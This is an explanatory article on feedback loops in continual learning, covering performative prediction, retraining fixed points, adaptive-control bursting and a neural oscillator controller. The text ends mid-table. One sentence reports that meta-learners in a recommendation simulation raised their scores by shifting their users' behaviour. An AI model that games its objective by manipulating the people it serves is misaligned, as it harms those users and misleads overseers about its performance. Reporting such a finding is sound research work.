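# Feedback loops in continual learning: models that retrain on data shaped by their own decisions

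## How a model comes to train on the results of its own decisions

A feedback loop in continual learning arises when a machine-learning model keeps training, after its release, on data that its own decisions helped to produce. An operator deploys a model, and its output determines things such as whether an applicant gets a loan, which video goes to the top of a page, or which patient gets a phone call after leaving hospital. A database records what happens next. Later, the operator retrains the model on the enlarged database and deploys the new version, and the loop repeats.

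A model can come to train on the results of its own decisions through routine steps. Retraining is the usual response when a model becomes outdated, and *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls it the "true and tried heuristic" for all kinds of data shift. But when a bank's model rates applicants as risky, the bank charges them a higher interest rate, which makes their loans harder to repay, and more of them default than would have at the ordinary rate. The next model trains on those defaults and estimates a higher risk, which the bank's records appear to confirm.

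The lending example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the theory of such loops its name. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I apologize", which perform an act by being said. A performative prediction likewise changes what it predicts, and so changes the data that developers later use to evaluate and retrain the model. This effect can be desirable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses the example of some US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. When the help works, many of those pupils graduate and the predictions about them turn out wrong.

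Continual learning has an older, narrower meaning, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey about language models, defines as training on a sequence of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. That definition does not specify where the tasks come from. More recently, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) extends the term to a model's whole life, including its use after release, and *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that learns from the environment's feedback on predictions it has made in deployment. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current large language models as largely static, because new training tends to damage old skills. A static model can still be part of the feedback loop if its successor trains on data from the period when it was in use. Retraining therefore includes both continuous small updates and periodic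 complete refits.

Engineers call a system a controller if its repeated decisions act on the world it measures. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a lending model that its owner retrains on repayments. Engineers also distinguish an open loop, in which the output never returns to the input, from a closed loop, in which it does. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this vocabulary to automated decisions. People who use these terms habitually ask whether a closed loop settles into a steady state and, if so, which one.

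### Drift from outside, drift from the model, and forgetting

A distribution, in statistics, is the full range of possible cases and outcomes together with how often each combination occurs. Training fits a model to one distribution, usually on the assumption that it will stay put. Concept drift is the failure of that assumption. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, define it as any difference between the joint distribution of cases X and outcomes Y at one moment and at the next:

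P(Xₜ₋₁, Yₜ₋₁) ≠ P(Xₜ, Yₜ)

The change may be sudden, gradual or recurring, like the difference in public transport use between workdays and weekends. Changes also differ in which part of the distribution they alter. If a hospital's triage system affects which patients arrive, but the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses, only the mix of cases has changed. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this covariate shift and use "concept shift" for a change in the relation between cases and outcomes, such as when a follow-up visit prevents a high-risk patient from returning to hospital.

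The source of the drift matters most for a retraining loop. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this intrinsic drift, and they call drift caused by a deployed model's predictions performative drift. A data stream can contain both. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines them using a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means the deployed model causes the whole shift and 1 means outside forces do.

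Ordinary drift detectors register only that the data have changed, so they cannot distinguish drift caused by the model's own predictions (performative drift) from other drift. To find the cause, Gower-Winter and colleagues replace some of the model's predictions with labels from a checkerboard pattern, switch the labels at set intervals, and test whether cases become more or less common where the label changed. On artificial data, this method reliably detected strong performative drift, but it gave false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs that contained none. It mostly missed weak drift when the intervals were short.

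Catastrophic forgetting is a different failure, which researchers on continual learning have studied since the late 1980s. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe it as interference, in which training on new tasks overwrites what the model had stored about old ones. In today's large models it is seldom sudden. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of such models, reports a slow loss of particular skills that is harder to notice. In both forms the fault is in the model, and the data may be sound. But a model that forgets nothing will still go wrong if its own decisions have distorted the data it trains on.

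The two problems also call for different remedies. A standard defence against forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes stored examples from earlier rounds into the training data for each new round. Rehearsal preserves whatever those examples contain, including the effects of the model's earlier decisions. The system in *CLaaS* rehearses experience from deployment, which the model's own outputs helped to shape.

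Distributional entanglement is an informal label for the state in which nobody can separate the training data from the effects of the model's earlier decisions. The nearest established term is "auto-induced distributional shift", which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced for an algorithm that changes the distribution of its own inputs. Entanglement is a condition of the records that auto-induced distributional shift and performative drift can cause, but do not always. For example, a bank that logged every interest rate and set a few of them at random could still work out what its model had done.

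Concept collapse is the loss of a category or distinction because the model's decisions have removed the examples that would show it. Statisticians would call this selection bias or, in the extreme case, missing support. The term is similar to "model collapse", which Xie and Hu use for the decline of generative models that train on synthetic output. Concept collapse is unrelated to "neural collapse", a geometric regularity in trained classifiers that is often beneficial.

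### Four routes from a decision into the data

Pagan and colleagues sorted the feedback loops in 24 papers, many of them about algorithmic fairness, into five types, according to which part of the decision-making process a decision feeds back into. These types affect the training data in three ways. A decision can select which cases appear, select which outcomes the database records, or change the outcome and related measurements. Their scheme leaves out a fourth way, in which the model's output becomes a training example.

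Whether people use a system depends partly on how it treated others like them. Speech-recognition products work less well for people with a foreign accent. Some of those people stop using the product, so the recordings then come mostly from native speakers, and the next model may be even worse with accents. Pagan and colleagues also simulated a video platform with 1,000 users, 504 of whom belonged to a group that was less interested, on average, in a certain video. Users left if the system did not recommend the video to them, and each new user's chance of belonging to a group equalled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the group of 504 had shrunk to 89 and stayed there. The two groups started at almost equal size, so the loop was not amplifying an initial shortage. However, much of the result follows from the strict assumption that users always leave when the video is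 not recommended to them.

Selective recording happens later in the process. The bank has the application on file, but it learns whether the applicant repays only if it lends the money. Similarly, an employer sees the work of only the people it hired, and police mostly record crime in the places they patrol. Pagan and colleagues compare the decision to a gate that lets a case's description and outcome into the training set together only if the decision was yes.

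In other cases, the decision changes what happens. When the bank predicts default and charges a higher interest rate, it makes default more likely. A navigation app that sends a whole concert crowd down the same side road instead makes its own prediction less accurate, because the cars fill the route it predicted would be fast. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, give an example from public services, a clinical system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Its outreach decisions become part of the patient histories on which the next model trains, so prediction and intervention are, in their word, "entangled".

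Such a loop can also correct an error. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation gave the platform a new, accurate observation of what a user liked, and over time the underestimate almost disappeared.

The most direct route is for a model's own outputs to become training data. In self-training, a common technique where labels are scarce, a model labels unlabelled cases, and the algorithm adds the confident ones to the training set as if the labels were true. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, stress that this changes the sample but not the population. The next model trains on data that depend on the last one, even though nobody has reacted to the last model's decisions. Outputs also become training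 data, on a far larger scale, when machine-generated text reaches the web pages from which later models learn.

Real systems affect their training data in several of these ways at once. A lender's refusals discourage some people from applying and leave gaps in the repayment records, while its interest rates change how many borrowers default. Knowing that a loop exists is therefore little help in predicting its effects, which depend on how strongly the model's decisions influence the data.

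### A recursion for watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reduces the loop to one line:

next prediction = independent signal + β × current prediction

The independent signal, which Hardt calls the stable signal, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model. The influence strength, β, is how much the next round's data change when the deployed model's output changes by one unit. The line depends on two assumptions. The average outcome for each kind of case must be the sum of the independent signal and β times the deployed model's output, and retraining must recover that average exactly, as least-squares fitting does with unlimited data.

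Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so a high prediction raises the watch time. The table shows four rounds of retraining for several values of β, with an independent signal of 10 minutes and a first prediction of 0.

| β | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
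| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 37.1 | settles at 200 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | swings, then settles near 6.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | swings for ever |
| −1.2 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | swings ever more widely |

With β = 0.5, the predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. This limit is the fixed point, the prediction that stays the same when the model retrains on the data that prediction produced. It equals the signal divided by 1 − β. Each round halves the remaining distance to it, so the starting value soon makes little difference. A first prediction of 100 would fall to 60, 40 and 30, also approaching 20.

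At the fixed point, the model predicts 20 minutes and visitors watch for 20 minutes, so an engineer who checks predictions against outcomes will find no error. Yet the independent signal is only 10 minutes, and the platform's own promotion adds the other 10. The prediction is correct if the platform uses it to forecast watch time under the current model, but it is double what it should be if the platform uses it to measure how good the video is.

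If β is the same for every video, the inflation doesn't change the ranking. Signals of 10 and 12 minutes become 20 and 24. Hardt's paper also covers influence that varies from case to case, and the ranking can change when it does. Once retraining has settled, a video with a signal of 10 and a β of 0.5 ends at 20, while a better one with a signal of 12 and a β of 0.2 ends at 15. The worse video ranks first even though every prediction is accurate.

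With β = 1.2, the predictions run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing. This is runaway drift, in which each round changes the prediction by more than the round before. The formula for the fixed point gives −50 minutes, which is an impossible watch time, and retraining moves the predictions away from it. After 19 rounds, the predicted watch time is longer than a day. In a real system, growth would stop at some limit of attention or screen space, and that limit would then determine the prediction more than the video does.

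β is negative when a higher prediction lowers the next outcome, as with the navigation app. The low outcome then lowers the next prediction, which lets the outcome rise again. These swings die out when β is −0.5, continue at the same size when it is −1, and grow when it is below −1. In this recursion, retraining therefore converges from any starting value only if β is between −1 and 1.

Pagan and colleagues warn against equating positive feedback with instability and negative feedback with stability, and the table has exceptions in both directions. They say that positive feedback does guarantee instability in linear systems, but this is too strong, because the run with β = 0.5 is linear and doubles the signal, yet still settles.

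Early figures can also be misleading. With β at 0.95 the predictions begin 10, 19.5, 28.5, and with β at 1.05 they would begin 10, 20.5, 31.5. The first sequence levels off at 200 while the second grows without limit, but in noisy data three rounds would hardly distinguish them. Operators can use better methods to measure β than watching the totals, and they can damp the updates so that the predictions settle even when their influence is strong, as Hardt proves. The same arithmetic applies to language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text, with the generated share in place of β.

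### When retraining settles, and on what

Hardt traces the general idea to 1928, when economists worried that a published forecast would change the economy it described. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues added a theory of retraining, including a condition under which retraining converges.

They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying the model. Retraining picks the parameters with the smallest expected loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the last model induced:

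θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

Their condition compares three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the distribution moves, at most, when the parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ of the loss measures how sharply the penalty rises as the parameters leave their best value, and so how firmly the data hold the model in place. The smoothness L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for L, which has nothing to do with Hardt's β.) One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εL/γ. If that factor is below 1, in other words if

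ε < γ / L

then retraining converges to a single fixed point from any start, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Influence has to be small relative to the curvature of the loss. The watch-time recursion fits in neatly: for squared error γ and L are equal, ε is the size of β, and the condition says that β must lie between −1 and 1.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In one of the paper's examples, a jump in the response is enough to prevent convergence. The outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no fixed point exists. The theory also assumes that the environment has no memory and responds to a model in the same way whatever came before it. But viewers form habits and borrowers still owe earlier debts, so real responses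 may build up over several rounds.

Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may not be the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best fit to the data it induces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces. Their illustration is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent. That forecast is miscalibrated, since the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time, but its error is lower because raising the forecast makes the coin more predictable.

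So there are at least three candidates for the right answer: 70, 75 and 83. Plain retraining converges to 75, but Krueger and colleagues found that other learning methods can go further. In their toy simulation of content recommendation, strong meta-learners, which use an outer process to tune the learning itself over many rounds, improved their scores by causing a shift in their users. When the model's influence is weak, the candidates are close together. Perdomo and colleagues bound the gap between stable and optimal models, and this bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

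### When a kind of case drops out of the record

Hardt's recursion also assumes that every kind of case that occurred before deployment keeps occurring in the data afterwards, and many deployed systems violate this assumption. If it holds, the model can change the mix of cases by any amount, because the fit for each kind of case depends only on the average outcome for that kind. The mathematics is the same whether a video accounts for a tenth of all viewings or a millionth, although in practice an average over a handful of viewings is noisy. If the video has no viewings, there is no average to fit, and the recursion does not determine the next prediction.

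Selective recording produces such zeros. Suppose the platform shows only videos with a predicted watch time of at least 5 minutes, and consider again a video with a signal of 10 and a β of 0.5. If the first model predicts 30 minutes, the platform shows the video, and the predictions fall to 25, then 22.5, and eventually settle at 20. If the first model predicts 3 minutes, the platform does not show the video, so the database gains no entry and the prediction stays at 3. The final prediction for the same video therefore depends on the first one.

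If a model overestimates interest in a video, its recommendations lead to viewings that lower the estimate, but an underestimate can persist because it prevents the viewings that would have raised it. Similarly, a bank that wrongly rejects an applicant doesn't find out that the applicant would have repaid. If it rejects everyone of a certain kind, it can no longer learn which of them are good risks, which is the simplest form of concept collapse. Most real models generalize from similar cases, so the estimate for an unseen video will shift somewhat as data on similar videos come in. This may correct the estimate or make it worse, depending on how similar the videos really are.

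Retraining on the same records cannot establish whether the predictions for unshown videos are right, because the records contain no outcomes for those videos. To find out, the platform would have to show a few videos at random, regardless of their predictions, and accept that some visitors will get a video they do not like.

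## Adaptive controllers that lose the data they need

A database can have an entry for every case and still lack the information a model needs. Control engineers encountered this problem in adaptive controllers, which estimate a machine's properties while steering it. When such a controller works well, the machine's output stays at its target and the log fills with nearly identical entries. These entries show that the current settings hold the machine at the target, but they are poor evidence of how the machine would respond to other settings.

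*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft fly in such varied conditions that a controller with constant settings would suit only a small part of their range. An adaptive controller instead repeatedly updates its estimates of the machine's unknown parameters from the latest measurements, then acts as if those estimates were correct. Engineers call acting on the estimates in this way certainty equivalence.

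In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum pointed out a conflict between the two steps. The controller must probe the machine with varied inputs to estimate its behavior accurately, yet be cautious enough to keep it running steadily. Feldbaum used the term dual control for balancing these demands, and machine-learning researchers call the same trade-off exploration versus exploitation.

### One equation for two unknowns

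Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed how a quiet adaptive system can suddenly become unstable. The example concerns a simple machine, or "plant", whose output y at each step depends on the previous output and on the control action u:

y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k)

Suppose that a is 1.2 and b is 1, and that the controller knows neither. Without control, the output would grow by a fifth at every step. The controller applies the rule

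u(k) = −θ1·y(k) + θ2·y*

where y* is the target and θ1 and θ2 are the two numbers it has to estimate. Putting the rule into the first equation gives

y(k+1) = (a − bθ1)·y(k) + bθ2·y*

The closed-loop factor, a − bθ1, multiplies any deviation from the resting point at each step. The correct pair, θ1 = 1.2 and θ2 = 1.0, makes this factor zero, so the output reaches the target in a single step. Deviations die out as long as the factor is between −1 and 1, which requires θ1 to be between 0.2 and 2.2.

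Now suppose the target is 1 and the output has reached it. The control action that keeps it there is −0.2, so every new log entry yields the same equation, θ2 − θ1 = −0.2. Both the true pair (1.2, 1.0) and the false pair (2.3, 2.1) satisfy it. But the false pair has a closed-loop factor of −1.1, so a deviation of 0.01 becomes −0.011, then 0.0121, and exceeds 1 within 50 steps.

Persistent excitation is the condition that rules out this ambiguity. It requires a window length N and a positive number α such that, for every starting step k,

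φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ + φ(k+1)φ(k+1)ᵀ + … + φ(k+N−1)φ(k+N−1)ᵀ ≥ αI

Here φ is the list of signals multiplied by the unknown parameters (−y(k) and y(k+1) in the example), and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that the signals must vary by some minimum amount in every direction, that is, for every weighted combination of the parameters, in each new window. At the target, φ is always (−1, 1). Adding the same amount to both parameters then doesn't change the fit, because the two changes cancel, so the condition fails however long the window is.

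When the condition holds and there are no disturbances, the estimates converge to the true values. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking does not depend on the condition, since the stability proofs guarantee that the output approaches the target whether or not the estimates are right. Engineers can therefore run a controller safely before its estimates are accurate, provided the assumptions of the proofs hold, but they cannot take good tracking as evidence of accurate estimates.

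### Quiet drift and the burst

Without disturbances, the standard update rule never moves the estimates further from the truth. Real machines always have some disturbance. Near the target, the rule corrects any change in θ2 − θ1, but an equal shift in both parameters leaves almost no error to correct. Small disturbances can therefore push the pair along the line θ2 − θ1 = −0.2 while the output stays close to 1. The direction depends on the pattern of the disturbances.

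Even small disturbances can push the parameter estimates far from their true values. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that for any false parameters and any limit on the disturbance, however low, some combination of signals leads a wide class of estimators to those parameters. In the example, if the output and the control action stay within 0.01 of their resting values, a disturbance smaller than 0.007 is enough to make every measurement agree exactly with the false pair of parameters. While the disturbance lasts, the controller steers perfectly with the false pair, because that pair is correct for the machine and the disturbance combined. Once the disturbance stops, the same settings make the loop unstable.

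The table follows the example from that moment, after a small knock has moved the output to 1.10. At each step the controller compares the action it took with the action its estimates imply for the observed change in output, and adjusts them by

φ·(u − φᵀθ) / (1 + φᵀφ)

| Step | Output | θ1 after update | θ2 after update | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 2.10 | −1.10 |
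| 1 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 2.17 | −1.02 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.37 | 1.95 | −1.17 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.91 | 2.13 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 1.45 | −0.89 |
| 5 | −0.14 | 1.39 | 1.40 | −0.19 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.12 | −0.16 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 1.15 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.13 | −0.13 |

This is a burst, a short interval of large errors in a system that had seemed settled. It ends because the swings provide the varied data that the quiet period lacked. By step 5 the estimates are well inside the stable range, and at step 9 the output is within 1 percent of the target. The data then become uninformative again, and the estimates stop changing near (1.33, 1.13). They are much better than before the burst but still wrong, and another disturbance can start the drift again.

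A weaker disturbance can cause an equally large burst if the quiet period is long enough. Tsakalis showed that the worst possible error depends mainly on how far the estimates are allowed to drift and on the size of the input signals. These are worst cases, with disturbances designed to mislead the estimator, so they show that bursts can happen and how large they can be, but not how often an ordinary machine would have one.

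### Estimates that settle on false values, and estimates that never settle

Noise can also leave the estimates permanently wrong. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1979 example from Borkar and Varaiya for Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. In 1985 Becker and colleagues showed that in linear systems with noise, estimates could converge to false values with nonzero probability. Such an estimate is a fixed point like those in the watch-time recursion.

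To address this, Campi and Kumar later proposed adding a term to the fitting criterion that favours models predicting low operating costs for the machine. When such a model is wrong, acting on it should produce higher costs than it predicts, and the discrepancy is new evidence. Their results need additional assumptions.

Parameter wind-up is a different failure, in which the estimates never settle. Many adaptive controllers change a parameter at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal, so the parameter is a running total of those products. Suppose the target is zero and the sensor has a small constant offset. The offset appears in both the error and the signal, so their product is a square and never negative. The total grows as long as the measured output differs from zero.

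In theory, a first-order machine, one that responds to control with a single simple lag, can tolerate the growing feedback because its loop remains stable however strong the feedback becomes. Real machines also have faster responses that designers leave out of their models. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) simulated a controller designed for a first-order machine on a machine with two additional fast modes, which becomes unstable under fixed feedback stronger than about 17. The feedback parameter started at a magnitude of 0.65. With a target of zero and a constant disturbance of three millionths, the output seemed to settle for a long time while the parameter grew, until the loop became unstable.

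Rohrs and colleagues found a second cause of instability, related to timing. When the target signal oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle. Corrections then arrived after the output had reversed, so they reinforced the swing instead of damping it. The swings and the parameters grew together until control failed. At 8 radians per second the lag was shorter, and the same controller settled even though the target's oscillation was slightly larger.

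They concluded that engineers could not rely on any of the existing algorithms in practice, since every real machine has unmodelled responses and disturbances. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that the slow form of instability had no counterpart in feedback systems with fixed parameters. The Rohrs counterexample showed that the original algorithms were not safe outside their idealized assumptions. It did not disqualify all adaptive control, although Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), described it as an attempt to do so. Later designs added protections against both drift and unmodelled responses.

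### Probing, and when to stop

The direct remedy for uninformative data is to make the data more varied. If the target in the example moves from 1 to 1.1 for one step, a controller using the true pair applies an action of −0.1, and the output reaches 1.1. With the false pair, it applies 0.01, and the output reaches 1.21. This small change in the target exposes an error that would have stayed hidden if the target had remained constant. Random holdouts, in which an operator decides a few cases without the model, serve the same purpose in a data loop.

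Probing has to be strong enough to stand out from the disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that bounded behaviour is guaranteed if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. Below that level, some systems have target signals for which the parameters grow without bound. But a probed machine is never quite at its target, and the probing continues to disturb it long after the estimates have become accurate.

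An obvious economy is to reduce the probing as the prediction error falls. But the prediction error was tiny during the quiet drift, when the estimates were getting worse. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, instead tie the strength of the probing, σ, to the estimator's own measure of uncertainty, p, which is the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix and represents the least-known direction:

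σ(k) = σ(0)·(p(k)/p(0))^β, with β between 0 and 1

Because β is below 1, the probing fades more slowly than the uncertainty. Oveissi and Goel prove that, with probability one, the probing and the uncertainty both go to zero and the estimates converge to the true values. They tested the rule on a system with six unknown parameters. They drove it with only two sine waves, although it needed at least three. Without probing, the parameter error levelled off above zero. The error went to zero both with random probing at a constant strength of 0.5 and with probing that started at 0.5 and faded.

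Convergence is slower when probing fades than when it stays constant. The theorem also leaves out much of what causes bursts, because it assumes that the machine is stable without control, unlike the one in the example, and that the measurements fit the model exactly. Since p never increases, probing does not resume if the machine later changes. Older schemes based on prediction error kept a small permanent minimum of probing, partly to react to such changes.

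### Restricting what the controller learns

Other remedies leave the data unchanged and limit the updates. A dead zone switches learning off whenever the error is below a threshold, so the controller does not fit its parameters to disturbances. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the controller leaves errors smaller than the threshold uncorrected. Tsakalis compared several remedies on a simulated machine that alternated between 85 time units of quiet drift and 15 of larger signals. The dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but made the average error worse. Its guarantee against bursts also fails if the machine's true parameters change slowly, because the controller may not detect the change while the signals are quiet.

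Leakage, also called σ-modification, continually pulls the estimates towards a preset value, usually zero, much as regularization does in machine learning. This stops wind-up but also pulls correct estimates away from the true values. In the example it would cause a burst. The data hold θ2 − θ1 at −0.2, and a weak pull towards zero moves the estimates along that line to the point nearest zero, (0.1, −0.1). There the closed-loop factor is 1.1 and the output grows, because this machine needs strong feedback to be stable. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, also note that bursts can occur with or without leakage when excitation is missing.

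Projection keeps the estimates inside a range the designer chose in advance. If the range for θ1 were 0.5 to 1.9, the loop in the example could never reach an unstable setting. But the designer must know the machine fairly well to choose such a range, and a cautiously wide one may include unstable values. In the simulation by Tsakalis, projection onto a wide fixed range kept every signal bounded but still allowed large bursts. A version that narrowed the range as data came in suppressed most of the bursts without increasing the average error. It needed more computation and a reliable bound on the disturbance at every moment. If the bound was wrong, the constraints could contradict one another and force a restart. Neural-network controllers have far more parameters, so keeping them all in a safe range is even harder.

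Another approach restricts the controller's behaviour instead of its estimates. *Data-conforming data-driven control* (Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu, 2024) penalizes a redesigned controller if it would take the machine far from the conditions in which the data were collected, because a model that fits those conditions may fail elsewhere. A new controller can change the machine's conditions all at once, so the method makes the change gradual, with fresh data at each stage. It needs an initial controller that is already safe, and one setting determines how much exploration the designer gives up for consistency with the data.

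Data are often informative in some directions and not in others, a condition Cao and colleagues call partial persistent excitation. Their algorithm identifies the directions the data cover and learns only in those. In the example, it would learn that θ2 − θ1 is −0.2 and keep its initial guess for θ1 + θ2. This prevents drift but leaves any error in that guess uncorrected. The definition of partial persistent excitation also requires the data to have no variation at all in the uncovered directions, which noisy measurements of a real output would not satisfy exactly.

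Several estimators of the same parameters can exchange results to fill in the directions missing from each one's data. This works only if their combined data cover every direction. If twenty identical machines each stayed at a different constant target, φ would be a multiple of (−1, 1) on all of them, and their combined logs would still determine only the difference between θ1 and θ2.

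## A neural controller on a simulated oscillator

Classical adaptive controllers estimate a few numbers in an equation whose form an engineer chose. A neural network needs no such equation, so engineers often train one on recorded data, freeze it, and install it in the machine. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) reports that networks for humanoid balance and for leg exoskeletons performed worse after installation and recovered only when they resumed learning. Lippi separates three sources of this drop in performance and tests whether continued learning removes it on a simulated machine.

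### Three errors

Closed-loop identification error arises before the network has controlled anything. A machine that would fall over on its own can produce data only while a regulator is running, and the regulator reacts to the same disturbances that affect the measurements. A home thermostat's log has the same flaw, because the heating works hardest when it is cold outside and the indoor temperature hardly changes. A model fitted only to heating and indoor temperature would imply that heating has almost no effect.

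Feedback in the data does not always cause this bias. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, lists several standard methods that fail on such data and one whose estimates still converge to the true machine. That method needs data that vary enough and a model flexible enough to describe both the machine and the disturbances, which for the house include the weather.

Action error begins when engineers switch on the frozen network. Its output changes how the machine moves, so the machine enters states that were rare or absent in the training data. For a machine with one state variable, Lippi's approximation of the shift becomes

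shift ≈ push / (1 − closed-loop factor)

The push is the change that the network's wrong parameters cause in the next state. The closed-loop factor is the number that multiplies any deviation at each step. If it is 0.8, a constant push of 0.1 moves the machine's resting point by 0.5. The cost rises with the square of this shift. The approximation holds only for small shifts in a loop that stays stable.

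In the experiment, tracking error is the mean squared difference between the machine's position and its target. It appears once the network learns during operation. The best parameters depend on which states the machine visits, and those states change as the parameters change, so the network lags behind a moving optimum.

### Why learning has to be slower than the machine

The online learner uses gradient descent. At each step it computes the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves them downhill by the slope times a learning rate, η. Lippi applies a standard result, that the loss falls at every step if

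η < 2 / L

where L is a curvature constant, the fastest rate at which the slope can change. On a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss with curvature L, each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point by 1 − ηL. This is the watch-time recursion again, with 1 − ηL in place of β, so if L is 10, learning diverges at any rate above 0.2.

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large networks often train beyond this limit without becoming unstable. Lippi also concedes that nobody can practically compute L while the machine is running. The experiment instead caps the length of the gradient at 0.5, a technique called gradient clipping. Clipping restricts the size of the swings but does not enforce the limit. For example, with L at 10 and a learning rate of 0.3, a learner with clipping can alternate forever between 0.1 on one side of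 the optimum and 0.05 on the other.

The bound also leaves out the speed of the machine, because the proof assumes that the machine settles fully after each parameter change. Engineers call this timescale separation. Without it, the learner keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections have already dealt with, because the measurements do not yet reflect them. Suppose the measurements lag d steps behind the parameters. On a quadratic loss, the learning rate must then stay below

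(2 / L) · sin(π / (4d + 2))

This gives 2/L with no delay, 1/L with a delay of one step, and only about 0.15/L with a delay of ten.

In *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) derive a more general limit that includes the machine's speed. The largest permitted learning step is proportional to the fraction of the remaining distance to rest that the machine covers in one step. All else being equal, the limit for a machine that covers 5 percent per step is a tenth of the limit for one that covers 50 percent. Staying within the limit is sufficient but not necessary, so faster learning may still work.

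Learning too fast can also change which answer the system reaches. In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) use the loss (y² − 1)², which has equally good minima at y = 1 and y = −1. From their chosen starting point, a learner attached to a machine that responds instantly settles at 1. When the same learner starts from the same point but is attached to a machine that overshoots like a lightly damped spring, it ends at 1, ends at −1 or diverges, depending on the learning rate.

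Slow learning also has drawbacks. *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation* (2024) mentions longer settling times and a poor response to changing conditions. According to *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators* (2025), a guarantee can require learning so slow that the controller performs badly. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) point out in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* that switching between two controllers can destabilize the machine even if each would keep it stable when left unchanged. They derive conditions under which an update is safe.

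### One hundred trials

The simulated machine is a simplified Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a spring whose force is not proportional to its stretch. It stands for one joint of an exoskeleton, with position x in radians:

x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) + 0.15·x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k)

Here u is the control action and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. Without control, the joint moves away from zero until it hits a stop at 5 radians. Its distance from zero grows by 5 percent per step at first, and faster as it gets further away.

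In the calibration phase, a simple regulator makes the joint follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 for 150 samples, or five cycles. A network with 8 hidden neurons trains on the part of the motion that the regulator does not account for. In the deployment phase, the regulator stays on, the frozen network adds its own correction, and the target becomes a larger wave. In the last phase, the network updates its parameters after every sample. Lippi ran 100 trials, each with different noise.

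The network's training error was only 0.0001, yet after deployment the frozen network diverged in 64 of the 100 trials. The first five rows of the table are averages over the other 36 trials, and the last two rows come from a separate comparison.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 0.2037 |
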